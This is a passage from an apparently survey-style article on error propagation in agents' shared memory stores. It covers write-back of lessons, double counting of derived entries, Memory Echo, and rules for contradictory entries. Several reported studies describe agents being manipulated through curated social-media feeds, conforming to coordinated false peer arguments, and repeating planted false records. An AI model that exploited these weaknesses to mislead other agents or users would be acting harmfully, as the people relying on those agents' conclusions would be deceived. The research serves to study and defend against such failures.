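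Periodic deletion did not help much in the one comparison available. Wang and colleagues tested a version of AutoRefine, which scores its skills and, every two rounds, deletes the lowest-scoring fifth of those that agents have used often enough to judge. It did better than plain abstraction memory in one of six settings, the same in one and worse in four. AutoRefine also retrieves and writes skills differently than plain abstraction memory does, so a better deletion policy might still work.

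The direct evidence that errors reproduce is only correlational. Wang and colleagues flagged an abstraction as harmful if the success rate of agents that retrieved it was at least five percentage points lower than that of agents that did not. In most of six settings, abstractions with a flagged parent were themselves flagged more often than others, by as much as 55 points. This could happen without any inherited mistake, for example if agents kept retrieving the same family of lessons for hard tasks. Wang and colleagues also do not report the group sizes needed to judge the gaps or check the totals against the underlying logs.

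### Guidance made afresh for each task

Wang and colleagues propose a design they call Anti-Persistence, which stores trajectories but not the lessons drawn from them. For each task, the system retrieves similar past runs and either gives them to the agent unchanged or has a model turn them into guidance, such as a strategy based on successes or warnings based on failures. It chooses among these options based on how well each has worked on similar tasks. After the task, it saves the new trajectory and discards the guidance, so *S*ₖ is always empty.

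They compared the designs over ten rounds. Each round had 50 training tasks, during which the memory could change, and then a test on separate tasks with the memory fixed. Besides ALFWorld, they used WebShop, where agents look for products, and ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments. The table shows success rates after the last round, in percent, averaged over three repetitions.

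| Model and benchmark | No memory | Stored trajectories | Stored abstractions | Both | Fresh guidance, discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
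| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 72.7 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 43.3 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |
| Average | 40.6 | 53.5 | 49.0 | 49.3 | 59.9 |

Fresh guidance had the highest average and needed the fewest model calls per task. It lost in two settings, both with Gemma. Storing trajectories and abstractions together did better on ScienceWorld (56.3% against 54.1%), and Reflexion, an older method in which agents write reflections on their failures, did slightly better on ALFWorld (98.0% against 97.3%).

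Agents with stored abstractions did better than agents with no memory in all nine settings, although the paper's title suggests that more memory makes agents worse. Stored abstractions did worse than stored trajectories in seven of the nine settings. Adding abstractions to trajectories also lowered success in seven settings, and in one case, Llama on ScienceWorld, the combination did worse than no memory.

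Besides what it discards, the new design differs from the others in picking a type of guidance for each task. A closer comparison used the same method for producing guidance throughout and varied only whether the system saved the guidance afterwards. Discarding it was better in all four settings tested, by 28 and 12 points for Llama and by 3 and 7 points for Qwen. Old guidance clearly hurt performance, though possibly because it suited other tasks and not because it was wrong.

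Two smaller experiments examined the quality of the skills. On 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone apps, an agent succeeded on 23% with no skills, 40% with correct skills and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. The agent completed about one fewer task with wrong skills than with none. On WebShop, having GPT-5.5 screen new skills raised the success rate of abstraction memory from 38.7% to 46.0%, but adding the screened skills to the fresh-guidance design lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%.

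Errors can persist even when the system discards lessons. Bad temporary guidance still shapes a trajectory, which the system keeps. An agent could later read that trajectory and make the same wrong inference.

### When the evaluator is biased

The cycle can also carry a preference that no single entry causes. Liu (2026), in *Memory Contagion*, had an agent write four answers to each question and store the one that an evaluator scored highest. One evaluator favoured longer answers and the other did not. Liu then gave later agents the memory built with one evaluator or the other and compared their answers.

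With DeepSeek V4-Chat, the preference for length reached the later agents. Liu measures the effect as the distance between the two groups' distributions of evaluator scores, where zero means no difference. The distance was 13.2 when the system stored the answers in full, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.1 to 21.1. It fell to 2.0 when a model summarized them first, presumably because summaries are short. The effect also grew with the share of biased memories, from 1.2 when they made up a fifth of the store to 9.7 when they made up all of it.

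The effect was zero in two newer models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though Liu ran the Claude test only once. A second bias, towards answers that cite authorities, did not spread in any of 15 controlled runs. The paper's abstract nevertheless lists a value of 11.45 for it, which came from a single run that Liu could not replicate. The study therefore shows only that one of an evaluator's biases can pass through memory in one older model.

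### Whether a larger store does more harm

A growing store does not have to make agents worse. In *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents* (2026), accuracy on questions that require several documents rose from 37.8% with no stored experience to a peak of 52.4% as the pool of past tasks grew to 1,000. That system retrieves memories selectively. *Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning* (2026) reports a smaller rise in success rate, from 44.4% to 48.0%, as a store grew from nothing to 50 experiences. The rate dipped at 30 experiences, when the agent could retrieve only two entries and sometimes missed the best ones, and recovered when it could retrieve more.

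Size can still be a problem when many entries overlap. *Decocted Experience Improves Test-Time Inference in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a memory store that worked better after its designers shrank it to an intermediate size by merging similar lessons. The full store returned closer matches to each task, but they were too alike to give the agent different ideas.

Reading more lessons at once can also help or hurt an agent, depending on their quality. Zhu and colleagues compared a standard lesson-writing system with their own, in which other models review each lesson before storage. Without any lessons, the agent succeeded in 78.1% of tasks. One lesson from the standard system raised this to 82.5%, but three raised it only to 79.3%. With reviewed lessons, success rose from 86.0% with one to 88.6% with three. The experiment does not show whether the additional standard lessons lowered success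 because they were wrong or because they were irrelevant.

Repeated experience is especially risky when conditions change. *Experience Rot* (2026) describes agents that had completed earlier tasks with a tool that then changed. They succeeded in 46% of new tasks with one earlier task in the conversation, 33% with three, and 26% with ten. When the tool had not changed, they succeeded in 97–100% of tasks. Agents that had only a written note about the tool did less badly, and they looked at the documentation in 24–34% of cases, compared with 2% for agents that had the whole conversation.

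The strongest models may benefit least from stored experience. According to *REM* (2026), the same records that helped mid-level coding agents lowered the performance of the strongest ones by several percentage points. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) reports that lessons from failed runs are useful but more likely to make an agent worse when given without the evidence behind them.

Errors in a growing store can also die out. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent that answers questions from a store of facts and adds each answer to the store, never deleting anything. Of 220 runs that began with nine false records out of ten, all but 3.6% ended with the store either mostly true or almost entirely false. If the outcomes had been spread evenly, 20.6% would have ended in between.

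A model's tendency to copy false records determined whether a run ended with a mostly true or mostly false store, and the outcome was usually clear within the first few steps. Stronger models were also vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended all 20 of its runs with a mostly false store. These results apply to records retrieved at random, and ranking records by similarity changed the outcome considerably. The simulation used facts, so it only suggests what might happen with lessons. It also found that the timing of a fixed supply of true records mattered more than their number.

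## When repeated entries are mistaken for independent evidence

In the request-limit example, the store held both the original note and the setup guide based on it, and each gave the limit as 100. Suppose another agent includes the figure in a weekly summary, and the billing agent copies it into its own notes. A search now returns four entries that agree, written by four agents in different words, but all four rest on one badly timed test.

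A program can find exact copies by comparing text, but paraphrases are harder to detect. Two entries from the same source can have almost no words in common, while two agents that ran separate tests might record the same result in the same words. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs each entry's lineage, meaning the links to its parents and its original source, but nobody recorded it in this example.

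An entry can even come to support itself. If an agent checks the original note against the setup guide derived from it, sees that they match and marks the note "confirmed", the confirmation is based only on the note itself. Wikipedia's editors call one form of this circular confirmation citogenesis.

Errors can also repeat without write-back. Several agents may read the same faulty web page, or make the same wrong inference because they run on the same model. In an experiment on write gates, described later, stopping agents from reading the store hardly reduced their false writes. Giving agents different models may not help much either. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) cites earlier research that found that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors even when they come from different providers.

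### How much agreement is worth

A second report supports a claim only if it could have come out differently. Another run of the payment test could have shown that the limit was wrong, but the setup guide could not have, because its author took the number from the first entry.

For numerical estimates, there is a formula for how many independent sources *k* related sources are worth. Shao and colleagues take it from a 1985 paper by Clemen and Winkler:

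*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

Here *r* is the correlation between the errors of any two sources. The formula assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution with the same variance for every source, and that every pair is equally correlated. The average of *n* independent estimates has variance σ²/*n*, while the average of *k* correlated ones has variance σ²[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]/*k*. The two averages are equally precise when *n* equals the expression above. Five sources are therefore equivalent to five independent ones if *r* is 0, about 1.67 if *r* is 0.5, and one if *r* is 1. If *r* is 0.5, even a thousand sources are equivalent to slightly less than two independent ones.

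Suppose that "yes" and "no" are equally likely answers to a question before any reports arrive, and that each source is right 65% of the time, whichever answer is correct. By Bayes' rule, each independent "yes" multiplies the odds in favour of "yes" by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. Five independent "yes" reports bring the odds to about 22 to 1, which justifies 96% confidence. Five exact copies of one "yes" report leave the odds at about 1.86 to 1, which justifies only 65%. An agent that mistook the copies for independent reports would be about 31 percentage points too confident.

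Many related entries fall between these extremes. For example, three agents might read the same test log and each misread it in a different way. Shao and colleagues model this with a source that may be wrong and three reports that pass on its answer with occasional errors of their own. Each report is right 65% of the time, and the correlation between the reports' correctness varies. The table gives the weight of agreeing reports, where one independent report has a weight of 1. The last column applies those weights to a question with even starting odds.

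| Correlation between reports | Second report adds | Third report adds | Total weight of three | Justified confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 65% |

The formula for numerical estimates would give 1.88 and 1.36 in the two middle rows, which is slightly too high. Both calculations show that further reports from one source soon add almost nothing, though a second report adds some evidence unless it is a pure copy.

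### Memory Echo

Repeated entries also take up space in the short list that retrieval returns, so several versions of one claim can push out the entry that would correct it. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines Memory Echo as the extra retrieval space a claim gains without new evidence. The paper tested single agents with their own memories, not teams with a shared store.

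One experiment used 190 questions from four existing tests and gave the agent a wrong answer to each, taken from another question. For example, the memory held "abstract art" as the answer to "Where did Caroline move from 4 years ago?" Each question was tested with three histories. In the first, the system stored the wrong answer once. In the second, it also retrieved the answer six times without writing anything. In the third, it wrote a new entry restating the answer after each of the six retrievals. All three histories then received the same verified correction, followed by 30 queries that did not change the memory and a final question to the model, DeepSeek V4 Flash.

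Li and colleagues measure how much of the retrieved list one source occupies with a score called Echo Density:

ED = ∑ᵣ *w*ᵣ*b*ᵣ*s*ᵣ / ∑ᵣ *w*ᵣ

The sum runs over the retrieved entries in order of rank *r*. The term *b*ᵣ is 1 if the entry descends from the original wrong answer and 0 otherwise, and *s*ᵣ measures how close the entry is in meaning to that answer. The weight *w*ᵣ = 1/log₂(*r* + 1) makes entries near the top count more. If the wrong answer itself comes first in a list of four and the other three entries are unrelated, ED is 1/(1 + 0.63 + 0.5 + 0.43), or 0.39. If its descendants fill the whole list, ED approaches 1.

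The table gives the range across four memory systems (A-MEM, Mem0, CoM and LangMem).

| | Stored once | Read six times | Read and written back six times |
|---|---|---|---|
| ED before the correction | 0.39–0.40 | 0.39–0.40 | 0.93 |
| Average ED over 30 queries after it | 0.19–0.20 | 0.19–0.20 | 0.66–0.68 |
| Correction retrieved | 100% | 100% | 69–80% |
| Final answer correct | 98% | 98% | 64–68% |
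| Final answer repeats the old claim | 0% | 0% | 20–23% |

Reading an entry repeatedly did no harm, but writing it back eliminated about a third of the correct answers. The correction was in the store in every case, but after the write-backs it competed with seven entries from the same wrong source. ED stayed nearly constant over the 30 queries (from 0.660 to 0.654 in A-MEM) because nothing in the store changed. The extra entries will therefore remain after agents stop writing them.

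The setup is artificial because the system wrote a new entry after every retrieval, and many of these entries were almost word-for-word repeats. Real agents write back less mechanically, and Li and colleagues do not estimate how often. On the other hand, most of the borrowed answers made no sense for the question, and a plausible error might have misled the model more often.

### Serving one entry per source

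The obvious remedy is to group entries by their original source and give the model only one from each group. Li and colleagues combined this with two other measures. Their method keeps old entries in the store but withholds them from the model once a verified correction has replaced them. It also tells the model to prefer verified facts and checks the answer against them. The complete method raised average accuracy from 82.5% to 92.0% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 78.2% to 91.6% with Kimi K2.6. The starting averages are well above 68% because they combine the read-only and written-back histories.

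Most of the gain did not come from serving one entry per source, as tests of the separate parts with DeepSeek show.

| Parts of the method in use | Correct answers | Answers repeating the old claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 10.6% |
| One entry per source | 65.1% | 9.5% |
| Replaced entries withheld | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| Both of these | 63.7% | 1.2% |
| Both, plus the verified correction as authority | 91.2% | 3.1% |
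| Complete method, with a final check of the answer | 92.0% | 2.8% |

Giving the model only one entry per source, with no other change, lowered accuracy by 17 points and barely reduced the number of answers that repeated the old claim. This rule limits a wrong source to one entry in the list, but that entry can still mislead the model, and the rule can also remove useful context. Withholding replaced entries stopped nearly all repetition of the old claim but did not make more answers correct. Accuracy rose only when the model also received the correct fact and an instruction to rely on it.

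The benchmark also helped the method by identifying which entries shared a source and which correction was verified, and the final check could copy a phrase straight from that correction. The method reached 100% with A-MEM and Mem0, but with CoM and LangMem the gain for DeepSeek was only two points. When the correction was missing or unreliable, the method lowered accuracy from 37.8% to 21.2% because it withheld the old entries without replacing them. It helped with shopping and medical questions but reduced accuracy on travel planning from 78.5% to 69.0%. Without the method, the agent never repeated an old claim in the travel tasks, so the method could only remove information the agent needed.

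### Telling a model to count each source once

Another approach is to show the model every entry and let it discount the repeats. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, found that a model can identify two reports as sharing a source and still count them as separate evidence. In one case, about the migraine drug erenumab, GPT-5.5 started with the main report of a clinical trial, STRIVE. The other available publications were a later analysis of STRIVE and the report of a separate trial, ARISE. When asked which of these two came from an independent study, the model chose ARISE in all ten attempts. In other sessions, it had to weigh the evidence after receiving the later STRIVE analysis, and it marked that analysis as independent corroboration all five times.

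Two more drugs gave the same result. However, the model correctly treated exact repeats and empty updates as adding nothing in all 45 control attempts. In two further cases, instructing GPT-5.5 to group the reports by trial reduced its errors from four in five attempts to none, and it still credited the independent trials. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, made the error in every attempt even with the instruction. The study covers few cases, and repeated attempts at the same case do not increase that number.

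A blunter instruction can make a good model less accurate. Shao and colleagues invented 2,976 yes-or-no problems, each with three reports from each of two sources. The prompt stated how reliable and how closely related the reports were, so each problem had an exact correct probability. Four current models answered the problems once as written and once with an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source. The researchers scored the answers by their average squared distance from the correct probability.

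Without the instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were within 0.001 of the correct probability on nearly every problem. When given the instruction, they followed it exactly. Where the reports were independent, this raised their squared error from almost zero to 0.044, equivalent to being off by about 21 percentage points. In the table of report weights above, an error of this size corresponds to answering 65% when 86% is justified, because three independent reports carry the same source label.

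Claude Haiku 5.5 needed the instruction more. Without it, the model gave three identical reports from one source a weight of 2.9, almost as if they were independent, when the correct weight was 1. The instruction reduced the model's error on those problems from 0.031 to 0.001, but increased it from 0.014 to 0.043 on problems with independent reports. It began to help when the correlation between reports was somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6.

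GPT-6 Luna benefited for a different reason. It tended to ignore the reports and repeat the starting probability, and the instruction got it to use the reports a little more. Its error on independent reports fell from 0.079 to 0.065, although it gave the answer the instruction called for in only 165 of 744 problems. Checking whether a model follows the instruction therefore does not show whether the instruction improves its judgment. Shao and colleagues recommend comparing a model's errors with and without the instruction on problems with known answers.

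A gentler note stated that copies and rewordings add no information, but that separate reports from one source may add some. It did almost no harm to any of the four models, but it helped less than the blunt rule where Haiku was double counting. The models also had exact figures, which a store rarely contains. When they were given only a verbal description of the dependence, Opus and Sol matched the full-information answer on only 319 and 435 of 998 problems, respectively. Both had matched it on all 998 with the exact figures.

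### Estimating the number of sources behind a set of entries

When the store has incomplete lineage, a system can try to infer which entries to treat as one source. Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Beyond Memory Majority* for stores that several agents write to. Their method assigns each retrieved entry to one or more hidden ("latent") sources. The assignment depends on the question, since two entries from one document may repeat each other on one question and cover different facts on another. The method uses recorded lineage as a hint but can overrule it.

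The presence of a source *j*, written *e*ⱼ, is the strength of its best-matching entry, so further copies do not increase it. The method divides each *e*ⱼ by the total to get a share *p*ⱼ, and then estimates the effective number of sources. With the setting that Lin and colleagues use, the formula is

*N* = 1 / ∑ⱼ *p*ⱼ²

If nine entries clearly descend from one source and a tenth from another, each source has a presence of 1 and a share of one half, so *N* is 2. A simple vote would favor the first source nine to one, but the method compares the two sources on other grounds, such as whether an entry came from direct observation and how reliable its writer has been. If it finds too few sources or the answer is still uncertain, it can reword the search or follow an entry's link to its parent, up to three times per question.

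To test the method, the researchers added paraphrases and summaries of some entries to existing memory benchmarks, so that related entries could outnumber those supporting the correct answer. On MemoryAgentBench, with DeepSeek V4 Flash, a majority vote found the correct answer in 33.5% of these cases, ordinary retrieval in 38.7%, and the best earlier method, in which agents debate conflicting documents, in 60.7%. The new method found it in 71.2%. That figure fell to 63.4% without the lineage hints and to 48.2% without the step that groups entries by source.

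The method used about 14,600 tokens per question, compared with 3,200 for ordinary retrieval and 28,900 for the debate. The main doubt is whether the grouping would work as well on the messier repetition in a real store, because Lin and colleagues created the related entries themselves and trained the grouping step on part of the same benchmarks.

### When agents agree with one another

Agreement between agents can mislead in the same way as agreement between entries. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) had five agents separately analyse the same feed of social-media posts and then judge whether it supported a rumour. The posts were accurate, but the researchers had chosen and ordered them to suggest a conclusion that the posts did not establish. By majority vote, the agents accepted 60–75% of the rumours,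 depending on the group of models. A judge that read the posts and all five analyses accepted 58–70%. Ordinary feeds would probably mislead agents less often, but five agents reading the same feed would still be relying on a single source.

Agreement among other agents can also make a model abandon a correct answer. Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, named this after the Mandela effect, the widespread false memory that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s. They asked 13 models 4,838 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after a conversation in which other agents were made to argue for the same wrong answer. In some trials, the model answered immediately after the conversation. In others, it answered in a new session with only a summary of the conversation as its memory. The table gives the percentage of originally correct answers that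 became wrong for seven of the models.

| Model | Right after the conversation | Later, from the summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.4 | 3.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15.5 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.3 | 34.4 |
| GPT-4o | 46.0 | 36.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 60.6 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 67.0 | 47.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7 | 85.1 |

All these models are now old, and results varied widely even among them. GPT-5 usually recovered once the other agents were gone, while Llama 3.1 8B did worse with the summary than with the conversation itself. In two models that Xu and colleagues tested with different group sizes, the effect grew with the number of agents and levelled off at about seven, although the extra agents had no new evidence.

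In another version, the other agents played roles such as an expert and a doubter who is eventually persuaded. For answers from memory, the paper reports that GPT-5 got 17.6% of questions wrong alone and 39.3% wrong in this version, but lost only 1.7% of its correct answers. These figures are inconsistent, so at least one must be wrong.

Telling GPT-4o to settle on its own answer first and justify any change reduced its losses right after the conversation from 46.0% to 17.8%. This works for facts that a model learned in training, but it would not help an agent that has seen the payment service's limit only in the store.

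Training a model to resist its peers had a drawback similar to that of the count-once rule. Llama 3.1 8B learned to reject false claims but also began rejecting true ones. When the other agents gave the right answer, it abandoned 38.5% of the answers it had first got right, compared with 1.5% before the training. Adding examples of helpful advice to the training data reduced that share to 1.1% and kept most of the resistance to false claims.

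### When a group corrects an error and when it adopts one

Real agents, unlike scripted ones, may object to a false claim. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of three honest agents in which one, two or all three had read the same false passage. The agents debated for several turns and then chose an answer. Three copies of the model with the same mix of passages also answered without any discussion, and their majority answer was used. Comparing the two shows whether a group resists the error because of the debate or because some of its agents never saw the false passage.

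When one of the three agents had read the passage, debate was never significantly better than the silent vote. On questions of moral judgment, debate was worse for all three models tested, by 7 to 12 percentage points. In a debate, a lone mistaken agent can win over the others, who would have overruled it in a vote. When agents disagreed with the misinformed agent, they adopted its answer no more often than they adopted a dissenting answer from an agent that had not read the passage. The misinformed agent did more damage because it disagreed with the others more often.

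When two or all three agents had read the passage, debate corrected some of the errors that a silent vote left uncorrected. For GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, debate raised accuracy by up to 24 points over the silent vote, or up to 29 points when the agents had to reach a consensus. With debate, Llama 3.3 70B did better on moral judgment and, when all three agents had read the passage, on factual questions. It did worse on commonsense questions.

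Agents that share a store are most like the group in which everyone has read the passage, because a search can return the same wrong entry to all of them. Voting doesn't protect such a group. Debate can, but the models have to correct the error from what they already know, since they have no other source. The comparison is loose, though, because Becker and colleagues tested conversations, not stored entries, and used only passages that two other models had judged to point clearly to a wrong answer.

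A one-sentence warning that the passage might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points of accuracy when the debating agents voted and up to 28 when they sought consensus. With voting, the warning did not significantly reduce accuracy when the passage was true.

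## How models choose between contradictory entries

Suppose an agent reads the payment provider's documentation and adds the entry "Payment service limit: 60 requests per minute" to the store. The old entry still gives 100, so the two entries contradict each other. This is an improvement, because *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* reports that agents that found only a false entry repeated it in 97–99% of tests.

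Before the billing agent can use the correction, its search has to return both entries. The agent then has to notice that they disagree, which is harder if one of them is a line in a long setup guide, and choose between them. If nothing in the entries justifies a choice, it should say so instead of picking one. Most tests of these tasks use assistants that remember one person's life, so they only partly show what would happen in a memory store shared by a team.

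### Why the newest entry is not always right

Many memory systems settle contradictions by date. According to *RegimeCouncil* (2026), most existing frameworks overwrite or re-rank an old value once a timestamped replacement arrives. In an offline step, *MindMemOS* (2026) archives the older of two conflicting memories. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) includes a fallback step in which a model compares a new fact with the most similar stored ones and labels it "duplicate", "merge", "contradict" or "novel". None of these labels lets the model reject the new fact as a mistake, and if it chooses "contradict", the system stores the new fact as the current truth and retires the old one.

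Preferring the newest value works well in an example from *MoM* (2026). A user tells an assistant that their best time over 5 kilometres is 27:12, and months later mentions in passing that it is now 25:50. A search for the user's best time typically returns 27:12, because the earlier message states it as a plain fact and so matches the question better.

In *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents*, Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) distinguish contradictions that come from facts that have changed, mistakes that someone has corrected, and claims that hold under different conditions. They warn against resolving all of these by favoring the newest entry. It is easy to find a case of each kind where that rule fails.

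Even when a fact has changed, the latest entry may not be the valid one. In *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, Guo and Guo (2026) use logs of decisions about which services may write to which databases, each made by a ranked source. If a senior source withdraws a service's access and a junior source later grants it, the withdrawal stands. Their rebuilt version of StateMem, an existing memory system whose model follows the most recent entry, did little or no better than guessing on these cases.

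The rule fails if an agent repeats a mistake after the correction. Suppose the documentation agent writes its setup guide from the old note, a day after the entry with the correct limit of 60 appears. The newest entry in the store then gives the limit as 100.

A model doesn't need to choose between claims that hold under different conditions. *MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who prefers coffee in the morning and milk in the evening. If the user mentioned milk last, a rule that keeps only the newest entry would discard the preference for coffee.

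The system in *Not All Memories Are Equal* (2026) ranks a team's memories above an individual's, then valid memories above outdated ones, and uses dates only to break the remaining ties. This order would protect a correct team entry from one agent's error, but it would also keep the team's wrong request limit over the correction from the one agent that had checked it.

Where a precise rule exists, an ordinary program can apply it more reliably than a model. In Guo and Guo's experiments, the model Qwen2.5-14B interpreted 35,743 of 35,744 single log lines correctly. When it had to work out from the whole log who had access, its accuracy fell from 83% after 8 events to 48% after 256, which is no better than chance. It was especially bad at noticing that access had been restored. After 64 events, it refused 11 of 19 services that had lost access and regained it. Similarly, the agents in Nakayashiki's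 experiment kept obeying a ban that a newer record had lifted. When a program combined the interpreted lines and gave Qwen2.5-14B the result, accuracy after 256 events was 80%.

Stronger models can read longer logs before their accuracy drops. The larger gpt-oss-120b answered 95% of questions correctly after 256 events and 87% after 1,024, compared with 99% for the program-built version. But someone has to define the ranks and rules before a program can build that version, and the notes in most shared stores have neither.

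### Whether retrieval or reasoning fails

Tao and colleagues tested six memory systems on 12 simulated users, each with about 52 conversations spread over four years. Some questions asked about facts that had changed, such as where the user lived. Others asked about fixed facts, such as a birthplace, that a later conversation had wrongly contradicted. The rest asked about preferences that depend on conditions. In the table, "found" is the percentage of questions for which the correct entry was among the first three retrieved, and "answered" is the percentage the system got right.

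| System | Changed fact: found | Answered | Fixed fact: found | Answered | Conditions: found | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 52 | 36 | 36 | 26 | 81 | 71 |
| LangMem | 78 | 50 | 32 | 19 | 20 | 16 |
| Letta | 54 | 40 | 42 | 22 | 90 | 84 |
| MemOS | 55 | 38 | 57 | 44 | 89 | 84 |
| Mem0 | 20 | 12 | 29 | 19 | 82 | 77 |
| Memobase | 59 | 41 | 53 | 42 | 30 | 24 |

Most wrong answers came from failures to retrieve the right entry. The main exception was LangMem on questions about changed facts. It retrieved the current value for 78% of these questions but answered with it for only 50%. Retrieving five entries instead of three helped only some systems. It raised Letta's average success at finding the right entry from 62% to 73%, but made almost no difference to Memobase, probably because Memobase had never stored some of the entries in a usable form. All six systems did worse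 when the two contradictory mentions were 20–25 conversations apart than when they were 5–10 apart.

When Tao and colleagues asked the systems whether the history contained contradictory information about a fixed fact, the best system detected the contradiction only 25% of the time. Memobase detected it 7% of the time, although it gave the correct value for 42% of the questions about such facts. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a system has dealt with a contradiction, since it may have missed the false entry.

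Two features of the test affect how to read the scores. A birthplace cannot change, so a system can tell that one of two conflicting birthplaces is wrong, but it may have only their order to go by, and in this test the earlier one is always right. The questions about conditions are probably easy because they name the preference and ask when it applies ("When does the user prefer milk?"), which helps the system find the right entry. Asking what the user would like to drink now would be harder.

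### When different agents hold the two halves of a contradiction

An agent that reads two contradictory figures has both in its context. If a team of agents splits up the reading, each figure may go to a different agent, and no agent can notice the contradiction until it has seen both.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, measured where such contradictions get lost. They used 11 legal tasks in which agents review a collection of documents and report any warning signs. They planted 73 contradictions by changing a number in some places but not others, and the instructions did not mention them. Three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5) did every task twice under three arrangements, with roughly equal spending.

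In one arrangement, a single agent did everything. In another, a lead agent could both read documents and pass work to other agents, called workers. In the third, the lead could not open any documents and had to delegate, and each worker received part of them. The table gives percentages of the planted contradictions, averaged over the models.

| | Single agent | Delegation optional | Delegation required |
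|---|---|---|---|
| Agents read both figures | 50.2 | 62.8 | 68.7 |
| Both figures reached the lead | 50.2 | 54.8 | 24.4 |
| Both figures appeared in the final report | 18.3 | 25.8 | 15.8 |
| The final report flagged the contradiction | 16.2 | 24.2 | 13.2 |

Requiring agents to delegate raised the share of contradictions for which they read both figures from 50.2% to 68.7%, but detection fell from 16.2% to 13.2%. Most of the loss happened in the workers' reports to the lead. Between them, the workers read both figures in 301 cases but reported both in only 106. A worker has little reason to mention a revenue figure that matches the rest of its own documents.

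Even when the lead received both figures, it often didn't flag the contradiction in its report. It did so 72% of the time when one worker had supplied both figures and 17% of the time when they came from different workers, although there were only 35 cases of the second kind.

Delegation was associated with worse detection only when the contradictory figures were split between workers. In those cases, the team detected 10% of the contradictions, while a single agent detected 19% of the same ones. When one worker happened to read both figures, the team detected 34% and the single agent 23%. These groups depend on what the workers chose to read, so the split contradictions may have differed in other ways too.

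The models also differed widely, which the averages do not show. Most of the extra reading came from Haiku, which went from 21% to 66% and detected slightly more contradictions as a result (18% against 16%). The two GPT models read only a little more, and the share of contradictions each detected fell by 5.5 percentage points. All three models detected contradictions most often when delegation was optional. However, both GPT models delegated in fewer than half of their runs, and each model's workers reported both figures in only 1 of 146 cases, so the workers' reports do not explain the GPT models' improvement.

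Like a worker's report, an entry in a shared store contains what one agent chose to pass on. If agents save only conclusions, a later reader may never see the figure that would have exposed an error. Asking agents to list key numbers with their sources might help, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this. It also would not solve the problem of agents missing contradictions between figures they already have. The single agent had both figures in its context about half the time but flagged only about a third as many contradictions as it could have.

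### What automatic replacement gets wrong

When a search returns both an old value and its replacement, the model may still give the old one. In *TASK Memory*, Zhao, Pu and colleagues (2026) stored a set of facts, revised half of them and kept both versions. With ordinary text search, Qwen3-8B gave the old value for 53% of the revised facts and Llama-3.1-8B for 14%. Both are small models from earlier generations, so current models may well do better.

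The obvious fix is to retire the old entry when the new one arrives. For each new fact, Zhao and colleagues' system looks up the two most similar entries in use. It compares their subjects using the model's internal representations, then asks the model whether the new fact updates the old one or is about something else.

With plain text notes and the subject comparison in use, this raised Qwen's accuracy on revised facts from 33% to 79% and reduced how often it gave the old value from 53% to 9%. Llama stopped giving old values, but its accuracy fell from 70% to 59%. The same thing happened when the researchers supplied perfect information about which entry replaced which, so errors in the replacement decisions did not cause the drop. As in the Memory Echo experiments, withholding the old claim did not ensure that the model used the new one.

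Zhao and colleagues got Llama to 96% by also adjusting its internal activity to make it rely on relevant notes. Without replacement, however, the adjustment pushed the model towards both versions at once, and the share of old values rose from 13% to 48%.

Automatic replacement also makes mistakes. Qwen missed 14% of the real updates, which left the old entries in use. The opposite error was more common in a store with several facts about each subject, where Llama wrongly retired 34% of the entries and a version that compared only the subjects, without using a model, wrongly retired 47%. In the payment example, a new entry about the service's timeout could displace a correct entry about its request limit. A system that makes such mistakes should at least keep the retired entries where someone can restore them. Replacing an entry also does not correct other entries that agents have already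 derived from it.

### When an entry contradicts the model's training

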